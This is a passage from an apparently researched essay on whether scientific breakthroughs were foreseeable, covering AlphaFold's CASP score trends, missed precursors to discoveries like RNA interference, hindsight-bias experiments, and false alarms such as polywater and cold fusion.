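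An account like this can distort the search for precursors, because every earlier paper that seems to anticipate the work of June 2012 makes that work look less original. The Broad Institute also stood to gain if the move into human cells looked difficult, and its opponent, the University of California, if it looked obvious. Lander's emphasis on the early papers and on the sceptics of September 2012 therefore suited the Broad, his employer. The sceptics did publish their doubts at the time, and anyone can check when the journals received each paper, but it is harder to verify what Zhang understood in a Miami hotel room in February 2011.

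## Was the leap in protein structure prediction visible in earlier results?

By the end of 2018, anyone who followed the public scores could have predicted that computers would soon work out the shapes of most proteins, and 2022 would have been a reasonable forecast. AlphaFold 2 did it in 2020, with a precision that at least one leading specialist had not expected until late in the decade. This is the only one of the five cases with a public measured trend, which a reader could have used to calculate a date.

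### The contest and its score

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but measuring the shape can take years. According to *AlphaFold* (2020), DeepMind's announcement of its result, public databases then held about 180 million sequences but only about 170,000 structures. A computer cannot try every arrangement, because a typical chain has perhaps 10^300 of them.

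John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP in 1994 to test prediction methods fairly. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have just measured but not yet released, or are about to measure. They send out the sequences, and teams usually have three weeks to return their models. Assessors who do not know which team made which model then compare the models with the measured shapes. CASP scores are unusually trustworthy because teams cannot tune their methods to unpublished answers.

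The main score is the Global Distance Test, or GDT. The assessors lay the model over the real structure and find the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, about the width of an atom). The score is the average of the four percentages, as *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* explains. If 40% of a model's amino acids are within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all of them within 8, the model scores 70.

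A random model scores 20 to 30. According to the organisers' report on the 2018 contest, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019), the overall fold is usually right when the score is above about 50, and many of the atomic details are too when it is above about 75. Moult regards a score of around 90 as competitive with laboratory measurement.

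Some targets resemble a protein of known shape, which a team can use as a template. The hardest targets have no detectable relative of known shape, so they are the best test of predicting a shape from scratch.

### Scores on the hardest targets

Progress was slow for a long time. Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* puts the best median score across all targets at 47 in 1994 and about 60 in 2002, after which it stagnated. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Harvard biologist who competed in 2018, plotted the leading teams' results on the hardest targets in a blog post, *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018). His curve was basically flat for the ten years before 2012, then rose slightly in 2014 and steeply in 2016.

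| Score on the hardest targets | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single team | About 40 | About 58 | 87 |
| Best model from any team | 52.9 | 65.7 | About 85 |

The first row combines figures from AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) with a blogger's reading of AlQuraishi's chart. The second comes from CASP's website, and its 2020 figure is the end of a trend line rather than an average. The second row is higher in 2016 and 2018 because it uses the best entry from any team for each protein. In 2020 this made little difference, because another team beat AlphaFold 2 on only four targets. AlphaFold 2's median across all targets, easy and hard, was 92.4.

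### Extending the line to 2020

AlQuraishi estimated that the first AlphaFold, DeepMind's 2018 entry, had improved on the previous winner by about 1.8 times the average gain per contest between 2012 and 2016. AlphaFold gained about 18 points, so the average gain was about 10. From these figures, we can work out what a forecaster would have expected of the best team in 2020.

| Forecast made after | Assumption | Forecast for 2020 |
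|---|---|---|
| 2016 | The average gain since 2012 continues | 60 |
| 2016 | The latest gain repeats | 76 |
| 2018 | The average gain of 2012 to 2016 returns | 68 |
| 2018 | The latest gain repeats | 76 |
| | *Actual score* | *87* |

These forecasts are rough, since they rely on readings from a chart and mix means with medians. The second is the most surprising, because someone who expected the gain between 2014 and 2016 to repeat would have predicted 58 for 2018, which is almost exactly right. AlQuraishi noted that this gain was about as large as AlphaFold's, although it made few headlines. But after a flat decade, it would have seemed rash to base a forecast on the single best result in years.

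The gain grew from 18 points to 29, and even the highest of these forecasts was 11 points too low. A careful forecaster would probably have predicted even less, because gains on a scale that stops at 100 tend to shrink near the top.

At least one outsider did this exercise in public. In *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, a December 2018 post on a personal blog, automatic-ally (2018) concluded from AlQuraishi's chart that about two more improvements of the same size would bring the score to 100. The contest is held every two years, so that meant 2022. AlQuraishi himself wrote that if the trend continued, the score might reach about 85 in four years, also about 2022, though he saw "no real reason to believe" that it would continue without new ideas.

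The trend predicted the other teams' results much better than DeepMind's. The average gain up to 2016 implied a score of 60 on the hardest targets in 2020. The next-best predictions scored roughly 62, about 25 points behind AlphaFold 2. But the other teams had learned from the first AlphaFold by then, so they might have scored lower if DeepMind had never entered.

### Amino acids that mutate together

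The steep rise after 2014 came from an old idea that amino acids which touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves. If a mutation makes one of them bulkier, the protein may work badly until another mutation makes its neighbour smaller. Researchers can line up the sequences of related proteins from many species and look for pairs of positions that vary in step. With enough correct pairs, called contacts, they can work out the fold.

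Researchers first proposed predicting contacts in this way in 1994, according to *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), the organisers' report on the 2020 contest. From 2000 to 2014 the method barely improved. Only about 20% of its most confident predictions were right, even though the number of known sequences grew enormously. During those 14 years, the growth of the databases would have misled a reader who took it as a sign of imminent success.

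Indirect correlations caused much of the trouble. Suppose position A touches B and B touches C, and each pair has a correlation of 0.8. A and C will then have a correlation of about 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8), even if they are far apart. A method that examines one pair at a time will wrongly predict that A and C touch.

Direct coupling analysis solves the problem by fitting a single statistical model to all the positions at once. The model gives a sequence of amino acids a₁ to a_L the probability

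P(a₁, …, a_L) ∝ exp[ Σ h_i(a_i) + Σ J_ij(a_i, a_j) ]

The first sum runs over positions, and h_i describes which amino acids position i favours on its own. The second runs over pairs, and J_ij describes how strongly positions i and j influence each other directly. The links from A to B and from B to C explain the correlation between A and C, so the coupling between A and C can be close to zero. Researchers then predict contacts where the couplings are strongest.

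By 2011 several groups had published methods of this kind, and at least one group, which included Debora Marks, had used them to calculate whole protein structures. AlQuraishi calls this first generation of methods a substantial breakthrough. It was a *partial success* nine years before AlphaFold 2, but CASP scores hardly improved at first. The methods needed at least several hundred related sequences, and most of the hardest targets in 2014 had too few. The precision of the best contact predictions rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016.

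Readers of the methods papers could therefore have seen signs of progress years before they appeared in the scores. The scores could also mislead in 2016. AlQuraishi's chart of leading teams rose steeply, but the organisers' trend lines, which use the best model from any team, showed very limited overall improvement until 2018.

### From contacts to distances

The next improvement came from deep networks, which are neural networks with many layers. Researchers first used them to predict contacts at CASP in 2012, according to *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2019). In 2016 and 2017 Jinbo Xu's group showed how much they could improve predictions. A table of which positions touch looks like a black-and-white image, so the group used the kind of network that recognises objects in photographs. Contacts form patterns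 because the chain coils and folds back on itself in a limited number of ways. A network trained on known structures can use these patterns to correct a doubtful entry from the rest of the table. By 2018 the best contact predictions were 70% correct.

A few weeks before the 2018 results, Xu posted a preprint that predicted the distance between each pair of amino acids, rather than only whether they touched. Some people in the field expected him to win. DeepMind had apparently reached the same idea independently and took it further. Xu kept only the most likely distance for each pair, while AlphaFold kept the probability of every distance and turned these into an energy that was low when the whole set of distances was likely. It then adjusted the predicted structure step by step to lower the energy.

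AlQuraishi was struck by how simple this was. DeepMind had begun with more elaborate methods for folding the chain and discovered only halfway through the contest that it could do without them. He also thought that combining Xu's distances with the folding software of Yang Zhang's group, which came second, might have rivalled AlphaFold. Hou's team came third and credited the same two ingredients for its result, deep networks and predicted distances. A well-informed reader in mid-2018 could have expected something like the first AlphaFold, though not necessarily from DeepMind.

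### What AlphaFold 2 added

AlphaFold 2 was largely a new design. Earlier systems reduced the related sequences to a table of pairwise correlations before passing them to the network. AlphaFold 2 worked on the sequences themselves, using attention, a technique in which a network learns which parts of its input matter most. It made a provisional estimate of the distances, used that estimate to focus on certain sequences, and repeated the process. AlQuraishi suggested in his second commentary, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), that this could help the network ignore sequences that did not belong and detect patterns involving three or more positions, which a table of pairs leaves out.

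AlphaFold 2 also produced the positions of the atoms directly. The first AlphaFold had predicted distances, and a separate procedure then found a shape that fitted them. DeepMind could now train the whole system on the accuracy of the final shape, so an error in the shape led to corrections at every earlier stage. DeepMind also built some known protein geometry into the network, and the network estimated how reliable each part of its answer was.

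Most of these parts were already available. Attention was common in machine learning. AlQuraishi had published the first system that could be trained as a whole to predict a protein's shape from its sequence, and John Ingraham and colleagues had developed another at about the same time. But neither system could compete with the methods based on related sequences, and AlQuraishi's did poorly at CASP in 2018. Anyone who judged the approach by its results had good reason to doubt it would succeed.

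Two common assumptions also turned out to be wrong. The first was that proteins with few known relatives would remain difficult, since predictions for them were still noticeably worse in 2018. In 2020 this gap disappeared among the hardest targets, although DeepMind later found in a larger test that accuracy still fell when there were fewer than about 30 related sequences. The second was that methods based on data could never reach atomic accuracy without simulating the physics. CASP had set up a category on that basis in 2008, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the assumption appeared to be incorrect.

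Faster computers don't explain the timing of the leap either. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors. The company called this modest by the standards of large machine-learning models, while AlQuraishi thought it was a lot for an academic laboratory.

### AlQuraishi's two commentaries

AlQuraishi wrote his first commentary days after the 2018 meeting, where another researcher had asked him, "What just happened?" He and many of his colleagues had feared that DeepMind had found a brilliant new principle, and were relieved to learn that its ideas were close to their own. But he was troubled that about ten people, most of them experts in machine learning rather than proteins, had beaten dozens of academic groups that had worked on the problem for decades. He blamed the groups' habit of keeping their methods secret until each contest was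 over. That habit also limited what outsiders could learn, since much of the latest work stayed unpublished for up to two years at a time.

He did not expect DeepMind to do it again. He thought others had left the meeting too optimistic, because a team like DeepMind enters a field only once.

In 2018 AlQuraishi predicted a median score between 70 and 90 for 2022. Privately he did not expect scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s. Two years later he heard that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, and he assumed that it had scored about 80, which would have been two years ahead of his forecast. After learning that the median was 92.4, he wrote, "Never in my life had I expected to see a scientific advance so rapid."

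Some people on Twitter quoted his 2018 post as a correct prediction, but he insisted that it was not. Hindsight bias usually makes people remember their forecasts as better than they were, so his account is more credible because it makes him look worse. He had also invented one of the parts that AlphaFold 2 used, so his error is strong evidence that the specialist literature did not show how well the parts would work together.

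In DeepMind's announcement, Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate and president of the Royal Society, said the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". That may be true of biologists who paid little attention to CASP. AlQuraishi, who followed it closely, was off by less than ten years on the fine detail and by about two years on the overall fold.

### Could anyone have predicted DeepMind's entry?

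In his second commentary, AlQuraishi explains why the problem suited DeepMind. It had a clear goal, plenty of data and a public ranking every two years, and by the late 2010s it had become almost entirely a machine learning problem. All of this was public before 2018, so someone could have listed protein structure among the likely targets for an AI company. But he identified these features after DeepMind had won twice, and a list of problems with similar features made in 2016 would surely have included some that no company went on to solve.

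DeepMind had been working on AlphaFold since 2016, but the scores could not reflect that work until it competed. Money was only part of its advantage. Kryshtafovych and colleagues estimate that the other teams together had far more people and computing power than DeepMind, but had split these among competing groups. AlQuraishi also emphasised the talent of DeepMind's researchers, who stayed for years and worked towards one goal, while academic laboratories constantly lose trained students.

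Extending a trend assumes that the same kinds of people will keep working in the same way. By December 2018 researchers in the field knew that this was no longer true. A forecaster could have allowed for a second contribution from DeepMind as large as the first, which gives the 76 in the table above. To reach 87, they would have had to expect a much larger one.

### What AlphaFold 2 did not solve

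In 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of single protein chains, and only five of its 93 predictions scored below 70. It did not predict how proteins fit together in groups, which is how many of them work. Proteopedia's *Theoretical models* reports that the success rate for predicting the overall fold and the points of contact in such groups rose from 31% in 2020 to 90% in 2022, largely because teams adopted a DeepMind method.

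At the 2022 contest, the best prediction for one large protein with several distinct sections still scored only 24, no better than a random model. Predictions of the side chains, the parts of each amino acid that stick out from the backbone, were also much less accurate than those of the backbone.

AlphaFold 2 also predicts a protein chain's final shape without showing how the chain folds into it. Biologists originally used "the protein folding problem" to mean both. In 2020 AlQuraishi thought that solving the folding process might take 5, 10 or 100 years, and he did not offer a date as he had before.

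## Which signs did specialists miss, and why?

In three of the five cases, specialists had seen the main signs but explained them away or gave them too little weight. With PCR and CRISPR, most of the people who needed the idea had not read the papers that contained it.

The table gives two lead times for each discovery, one from the first published precursor and one from the first strong sign. A sign is strong if a well-read specialist could have used it to defend a forecast to sceptical colleagues.

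| Discovery | Precursors | From first precursor | From first strong sign | Who could read the signs | What they showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | Stated idea, unexplained results, available parts, unpublished knowledge | 4 years (Noddack, 1934) | 14 months (Bohr and Kalckar's theory, October 1937) | Uranium groups, a few theorists | That; how, from 1937 |
| Cloning | Stated ideas, partial successes, unpublished knowledge | 58 years (Spemann, 1938) | 7 years (sheep from inner-cell-mass nuclei, 1989) | Livestock embryologists; the public from March 1996 | That and how |
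| PCR | Stated idea, available parts, unpublished knowledge | 12 years (Kleppe and colleagues, 1971) | 2 to 5 years (easier supply of primers, 1978 to 1981) | Any molecular biologist | How |
| CRISPR | Stated idea, partial success, available parts | 4 years (Marraffini and Sontheimer, 2008) | 2 years (proof of cutting, November 2010) | Mostly microbiologists | That; how, from 2010 |
| Protein structure | Stated idea, partial success, available parts, measured trend | 48 years (Anfinsen, 1972) | 2 years (contest scores, December 2018) | Anyone | That and roughly when |

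The first precursors appeared 4 to 58 years before the surprises, but the strong signs appeared only 1 to 7 years before. Readers at the time probably had less warning than that, since strong signs are easier to pick out once the outcome is known. Only the protein contest gave readers a basis for estimating when the surprise would come.

### Why specialists missed the signs

In both fission and cloning, experts declared more to be impossible than their evidence supported. Physicists applied a theory of alpha decay to fragments of any size, and McGrath and Solter drew a conclusion about all mammals from mouse nuclei in fertilised eggs. Both claims were well supported in a narrower form, which a reader could have found by checking what had failed and under what conditions.

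Scientists also dealt with anomalies one at a time. The Berlin group added assumptions to its decay scheme as awkward half-lives accumulated. Sceptics of cloning found a separate explanation for Willadsen's lambs, and they missed the sign partly because that explanation was reasonable.

Specialists missed some ideas that appeared in another discipline's journals. Noddack published her remark about fission in a chemistry journal, and the evidence for CRISPR appeared in papers about bacterial immunity.

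Distrust of the author is the weakest explanation for why specialists missed these signs. Noddack had earlier claimed to have discovered an element, which others disputed, and Mullis's colleagues at Cetus took little interest in his poster, but in both cases the doubters also had sound technical reasons.

Specialists often missed a discovery because nobody had both the means and the motive to combine its parts. Szilard wanted a chain reaction, but Fermi had the uranium and the neutrons. Gene editors wanted a way to cut DNA at a chosen sequence, but microbiologists had the protein that could do it. PCR is a partial exception, since Wallace had both the means and the motive and still missed it.

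In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke sorted failed predictions into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has the relevant facts but rejects what they imply. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster does not allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. AlQuraishi's 2018 forecast was a mild failure of nerve, since he had the scores but doubted that they would keep rising so fast. McGrath and Solter's claim was a failure of imagination, because nobody had yet shown what an unfertilised mammalian egg could do. Most gene-editing researchers in 2009 fit neither kind, because the fact they lacked had already been published in another field.

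### Near misses in RNA interference

These explanations come from studying successful discoveries and asking why they took so long. Sen Chai, who studies innovation at ESSEC Business School, instead interviewed scientists who had come close to discovering RNA interference, in which double-stranded RNA switches off the gene whose sequence it matches (*Near Misses in the Breakthrough Discovery Process*, 2017). Andrew Fire and Craig Mello identified double-stranded RNA as the trigger in 1998 and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2006.

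By 1998, signs of RNA interference had been in print for eight years. In 1990, plant biologists tried to darken petunias by adding pigment genes and got white or patchy flowers. Others reported similar gene silencing in a fungus in 1992, in worms in 1995 and in virus-infected plants in 1997. In an earlier draft, *Moving Beyond Bibliometrics* (2013), Chai traced the citations in the last three papers. The plant and fungus researchers cited each other, but neither group cited the worm researchers or was cited by them.

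The worm result was especially odd. Two biologists, Guo and Kemphues, had injected a strand of RNA designed to pair with a gene's message and block it. As a control, they injected the opposite strand, which should have done nothing. It silenced the gene too. They reported this but didn't investigate it further. One of them told Chai that once they knew the effect was specific to the gene, they cared only that they could use it. Many laboratories wanted a quick way to switch off genes, because breeding mutant animals was slow and expensive.

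Chai identifies three ways scientists missed the discovery: they failed to recognise an anomaly, resisted a solution that contradicted accepted theory, or failed to connect results from different communities. Most animal researchers treated silencing as a tool and never asked how it worked. Plant researchers did ask, but they focused on the DNA they had inserted and thought RNA was too unstable to be worth introducing.

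She also tested whether publication records could have identified the discoverers in advance. Among 3,910 scientists, measures such as experience, breadth of collaboration and institutional prestige explained only 0.6% of the variation in who wrote the 1998 paper.

For *On the Brink of a Breakthrough?*, Chai spoke to 18 scientists about a single discovery more than a decade after it happened, so hindsight may have coloured their answers. She reduced that risk by checking the interviews against the scientists' papers and the Nobel lectures, and she suggests repeating the study on other Nobel discoveries. Ignoring odd results is also often sensible, since many turn out to be errors.

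### Facts that nobody has put together

The petunia and worm findings are close to what Don Swanson, an information scientist in Chicago, called "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes this as published knowledge that is split between fields whose researchers are unaware of one another. If researchers in one field show that A affects B, and researchers in another show that B affects C, then A may affect C, even though no paper mentions both A and C.

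Swanson's best-known example concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers narrow sharply in the cold. One group of papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and another group reported that people with Raynaud's tend to have viscous blood. In 1986 Swanson suggested that fish oil might help people with the syndrome. Swanson (1989) reported in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* that a clinical trial had supported the idea.

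The support was modest. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes 32 patients who took either fish oil or olive oil. In the fish-oil group, the median time before an attack in the laboratory rose from about 31 minutes to about 47 after six weeks. The benefit appeared only in patients with the primary form, which has no underlying disease. Among those who had attacks at the start, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in five of the 11 patients on fish oil, compared with one of the nine on olive oil.

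Bringing the two sets of papers together would not have been enough to pick out fish oil. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked everything connected to Raynaud's by the number of intermediate links. Fish oil came 1,025th, and 1,512th on a more refined measure. Swanson had not searched this way, but a reader who did would have needed some other reason to prefer fish oil to the more than a thousand candidates ranked above it.

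Specialists can overlook even a direct report. *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (Swanson, 2011) describes a 1973 article by H. Vosgerau, who had stopped migraine attacks in ten patients with magnesium injections. Only two papers cited it over the next 15 years. In 1988 Swanson published 11 indirect connections between magnesium and migraine and drew attention to the few direct reports. Three of those reports received about 57 citations over the following decade. Swanson guessed that people had ignored Vosgerau because nobody knew how magnesium could affect migraine. Noddack's suggestion also lacked a mechanism, and physicists accepted fission quickly once Meitner and Frisch had explained it.

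*Towards an Explanatory and Computational Theory of Scientific Discovery* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2009) describes a 1971 model by William Goffman and Harmon that divides the process of discovery into four states. In the third, researchers have all the information they need but have not put it in the right order. PCR was in this state in about 1981. But researchers may not be able to distinguish this state from one in which a vital fact is still missing, so the third state is easier to identify afterwards.

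### Outsiders and new tools

If the missing fact is often in another field, people who cross between fields should make more than their share of important discoveries. *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) tested this on millions of papers and patents. It measured how far each team's previous publications were from the field of the journal that published its new paper. In biomedicine, papers from the teams furthest from their previous fields were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be among the 10% most cited of their year, so roughly a third of them were. This distance predicted high citation better than the mix of backgrounds within a team did.

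DeepMind's work on proteins fits the pattern, but Noddack's paper does not. Although she was a chemist writing about a nuclear physics problem, she published the paper for other chemists.

Shi and Evans could count only papers that had passed peer review. In the *Peer Review File* for their article, one reviewer pointed out that many unusual combinations are crackpot ideas that never pass it. The outsiders who convince a distant field's reviewers are therefore an unusually strong group. The same reviewer noted that the method does not predict future surprising discoveries.

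New tools may be a better guide to timing. *Predictable serendipity* (2026) covers more than 750 major discoveries, including all those that won Nobel Prizes. About one in six involved a reported moment of serendipity, but these typically came soon after someone first used a powerful new tool. The discovery of X-rays, for example, followed the use of the discharge tube. Other researchers with the same tool could have made the same finding. Fission, discovered six years after the neutron, fits this pattern fairly well, as does PCR, which followed the arrival of cheap primers. But because the study starts from discoveries, it cannot show how many powerful new tools led to nothing comparable.

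### Does simultaneous discovery prove that the signs were visible?

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The sociologist Merton (1963) noted that historians, inventors, lawyers and Marxists had all remarked on such "multiples" over the previous century and a half. In 1961 he had argued that all discoveries are in principle multiples and that those made only once are the ones that need explaining (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). One of his arguments, as the historian John Hedley Brooke summarises it, is that scientists worry about priority because they know that others are close behind, so a lone discoverer has usually just beaten the rest.

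Even if Merton is right, the signs of most discoveries need not have been visible to outsiders. Near-simultaneous discovery shows only that people at the frontier saw the opportunity, and they knew about their own failed experiments, conversations at meetings and unpublished results. In the CRISPR race of 2012, two groups took the same step within months, but an outside observer had only the journals, where experts were still expressing doubts in September about whether CRISPR would work in human cells.

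RNA interference shows that a result can surprise specialists in one field even when those in another expect it. In 1998, Fire and Mello, working in animals, and a separate plant group both found that double-stranded RNA silences genes. One plant scientist told Chai that people in that field had fully expected this, whereas animal researchers were astonished by Fire and Mello's result.

Merton's multiples also include discoveries made years apart. Many of Henry Cavendish's results remained unknown after his death, and other scientists rediscovered them. PCR is a similar case if Mullis invented it without having learned of the 1971 plan. Such a repeated discovery is evidence that the later discoverer missed the earlier sign.

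### Which signs were strongest?

A partial success that contradicts a claim of impossibility is a good candidate for a missed sign, because it removes the main reason for disbelief and often demonstrates the method too. Cloning is the clearest example. In 1986, Willadsen's lambs weakened the claim that mammals could not be cloned, and the 1989 result with older sheep embryos was harder to dismiss.

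The other four discoveries had no equally clear sign of this kind. Nobody had partly split a nucleus, and there was no well-known claim that PCR was impossible. Moving CRISPR into *E. coli* did not resolve doubts about using it in human cells. AlphaFold 2 itself disproved the assumption that data-based methods could never predict protein structures with atomic accuracy.

The other candidate is a growing number of special assumptions. By 1937 an outsider who knew some physics could have noticed how much of the Berlin group's decay scheme existed only to save the theory. But that outsider would have learned only that something was wrong, and might well have blamed the chemistry, as Hahn did with Joliot-Curie's results. An accumulation of special assumptions is therefore a good reason to run a cheap, decisive experiment, such as Frisch's with the ionisation chamber, but a poor basis for forecasting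 a particular discovery. It can also be hard to see, as in RNA interference, where the anomalies were scattered across several fields.

A third kind of sign, which fits more of the cases, is an idea stated years earlier that has just lost its main obstacle. Noddack's suggestion became plausible when Bohr and Kalckar's theory allowed a nucleus to change shape. The 1971 plan for PCR became practical when primers became cheap, and the CRISPR suggestion of 2008 became much stronger when Garneau and colleagues showed that the system cuts DNA. In each case the idea was weak when it appeared, and the later development attracted attention for other reasons. To connect the two, a reader would have had to remember the idea and its obstacle for two to ten years, along with many other ideas that never came to anything.

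## Could a reader at the time have told true signs from false ones?

A reader at the time could rarely have told a true sign from a false one from the published papers alone. Some claims that failed had eminent supporters, papers in *Nature* and *Science*, and apparent confirmation from other laboratories, while some that succeeded had none of these. But a careful reader could often have worked out which experiment would settle the question. If that experiment was cheap, it was much less important to predict which claims would hold up.

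It is hard to judge what earlier readers could have known, because nobody can now read Noddack's paper without knowing that uranium splits.

### What knowing the outcome does to a reader

Psychologists have measured how much knowing an outcome distorts judgment. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on students in Israel. Each student read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that the British in India began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and then gave the probability of each of four outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true, which was false for three of those groups.

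Students who read only the passage gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who believed it had happened gave it 57%. For a Gurka victory, the figures were 21% and 38%. Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases, which gave him 24 such comparisons. The reported outcome seemed more likely in every one, by 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average.

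The outcome students believed in also affected which facts they thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated the importance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.1. Anyone searching for precursors can make the same error. A reader in 1934 had no reason to give the few lines about large fragments in Noddack's paper more weight than the pages on manganese, even though those lines now look like the paper's main point.

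Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff told 80 students what had happened and asked them to answer as if they had not known, their estimates still shifted by 9.2 points. When he asked another class to guess the answers of students who did not know the outcome, the shift was 8.7 points. People also misremembered their own predictions. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were. Afterwards, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they thought had happened.

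Other psychologists who repeated the 1975 work got mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two later failures. The failures are a reason not to rely on an exact figure such as 10.8 points. But Mandel reports in *A Nonobvious Comparison* that the bias itself has appeared in many other settings, including surgeons' appraisals of operations and voters' election predictions.

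### Baseballs and fishing lures

Gregory Mandel, a law professor, ran experiments that come closer to testing whether a discovery was foreseeable. For *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006), he gave mock jurors about a page describing a practical problem and the relevant earlier inventions. One problem was how to teach baseball pitching without individual coaching, which an inventor had solved by marking finger positions on the ball. The other was how to make a fishing lure taste salty, which an inventor had solved by adding salt to the plastic. One group judged whether a solution would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. Another group read the same page with one added sentence that revealed the invention.

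In the original experiment and a repeat combined, 34% of the jurors who did not know about the marked baseball thought a solution was obvious, compared with 71% of those who did. For the lure, the figures were 23% and 54%. Warning the jurors about hindsight made no significant difference. The effect for the baseball was larger than in four studies of other legal judgments, in which hindsight changed the decisions of 24% to 34% of mock jurors or judges.

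Lunney and Johnson (2012), in *Not So Obvious After All*, object that Mandel asked jurors without hindsight whether *a* solution was obvious, but asked jurors with hindsight whether *this* solution was. The objection is fair, but the same difference separates a historian, who can ask whether fission was foreseeable, from a physicist in 1934, who could only ask what, if anything, was about to happen. Lunney and Johnson also argue that jurors who know little about a field may reasonably treat the solution as evidence of how hard the problem was, in which case the gap between the two groups would partly reflect learning rather than bias.

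They tried their own version, in which the problem was to design a cheap toothbrush that cleaned between teeth as well as floss does and behind them as well as an ultrasonic brush does. Of the students who did not know the answer, 48% thought a solution would be obvious, compared with 70% of those who did. A third group read about four designs and was told that an inventor had developed only one of them, but not which one. In this group, 38% called the real design obvious, so the effect of hindsight disappeared.

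That result is fragile. The real design always came second on the list, and 90% of the group called the first one obvious. When another group wrote down their own ideas before seeing the four designs, the share who called the real one obvious rose to 58%. Still, students who saw the real design among three failures were closer to the position of a reader at the time.

### Searching backwards from success

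Histories of discovery rarely include the suggestions that came to nothing, because historians work backward from actual discoveries. A historian who starts from fission, for example, can search the journals of the 1930s for anything resembling it and find Noddack's suggestion. This *selection on success* can make a kind of sign look far more reliable than it is.

All five discoveries followed a stated idea, which suggests that major discoveries often do. But someone reading a new paper needs to know how often a stated idea leads to a discovery, and that can't be calculated from five successes alone.

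Lunney and Johnson discuss a similar problem in patent law. A judge once proposed picturing the inventor in a workshop with all the earlier inventions hanging on the walls. Lunney and Johnson add that the unhelpful inventions must hang there too, and that the inventor's task may then look impossible. A reader of the scientific literature in 1934 would have found Noddack's suggestion alongside Koblic's bohemium and Fermi's element 93, both mistakes. By 1986, the literature included both Willadsen's lambs and Illmensee's cloned mice, which nobody could reproduce.

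### Polywater, cold fusion and LK-99

A *false alarm* is a sign that looks like a precursor but leads to no discovery. These three are among the best known.

| Claim | What its supporters reported | What others found | How long it took to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polywater, 1962 | A thick new form of water | Ordinary water with impurities | About nine years for most chemists (19 months after the most persuasive paper); 11 years for the claim's originator |
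| Cold fusion, March 1989 | Nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature | No reliable extra heat and far too few neutrons | About six weeks for most physicists; eight months for a US government panel |
| LK-99, July 2023 | A superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure | A poor conductor with impurities | Less than a month |

The Soviet chemist Boris Deryagin reported that water condensed in very thin glass tubes could turn into a liquid as viscous as molasses, later called polywater. Other laboratories made it easily. According to Slate (2013), two researchers at the US National Bureau of Standards used freshly drawn tubes to avoid contamination and still got polywater within about 18 hours. In June 1969 they and Ellis Lippincott, a well-known spectroscopist, published a spectrum in *Science*. According to the magazine Distillations, this seemed to many chemists to be the definitive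 analysis that sceptics had been waiting for.

Readers already had good reason for caution two months earlier. The Skeptic's *Nothing but a Dirty Film?* recounts that a scientist named Pethica had confirmed some of Deryagin's results in *Nature*, but had warned that nobody would know whether polywater was a new substance or an impure solution until someone made it in large amounts. Nobody ever did, and Time's *Doubts about Polywater* reported that the world's supply would hardly fill a vodka glass.

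In June 1970 Dennis Rousseau, a chemist at Bell Labs, analysed sweat wrung from his T-shirt after a game of handball. Its infrared spectrum resembled that of polywater. *Science* published his findings in January 1971. By October 1973 Deryagin himself had accepted that impurities explained polywater's properties, as Physics Today's *Anomalous water* (1973) reported.

Cold fusion began with a press conference in Utah by the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann. They had used a palladium electrode to pass a current through heavy water, whose hydrogen is the heavier isotope deuterium. They reported more heat than chemistry could explain and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing. A physicist could check this with simple arithmetic. When two deuterium nuclei fuse in the known way, they release about 3.7 MeV on average, and about half of the reactions emit a neutron. One watt of heat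 should therefore come with nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill anyone who worked beside the apparatus for long. Pons and Fleischmann were in good health and had reported millions of times fewer neutrons than that.

Several laboratories announced confirmations, but one at Georgia Tech withdrew its confirmation within days, after finding that its neutron detector responded to heat. By early May other groups had reported finding neither the heat nor the neutrons.

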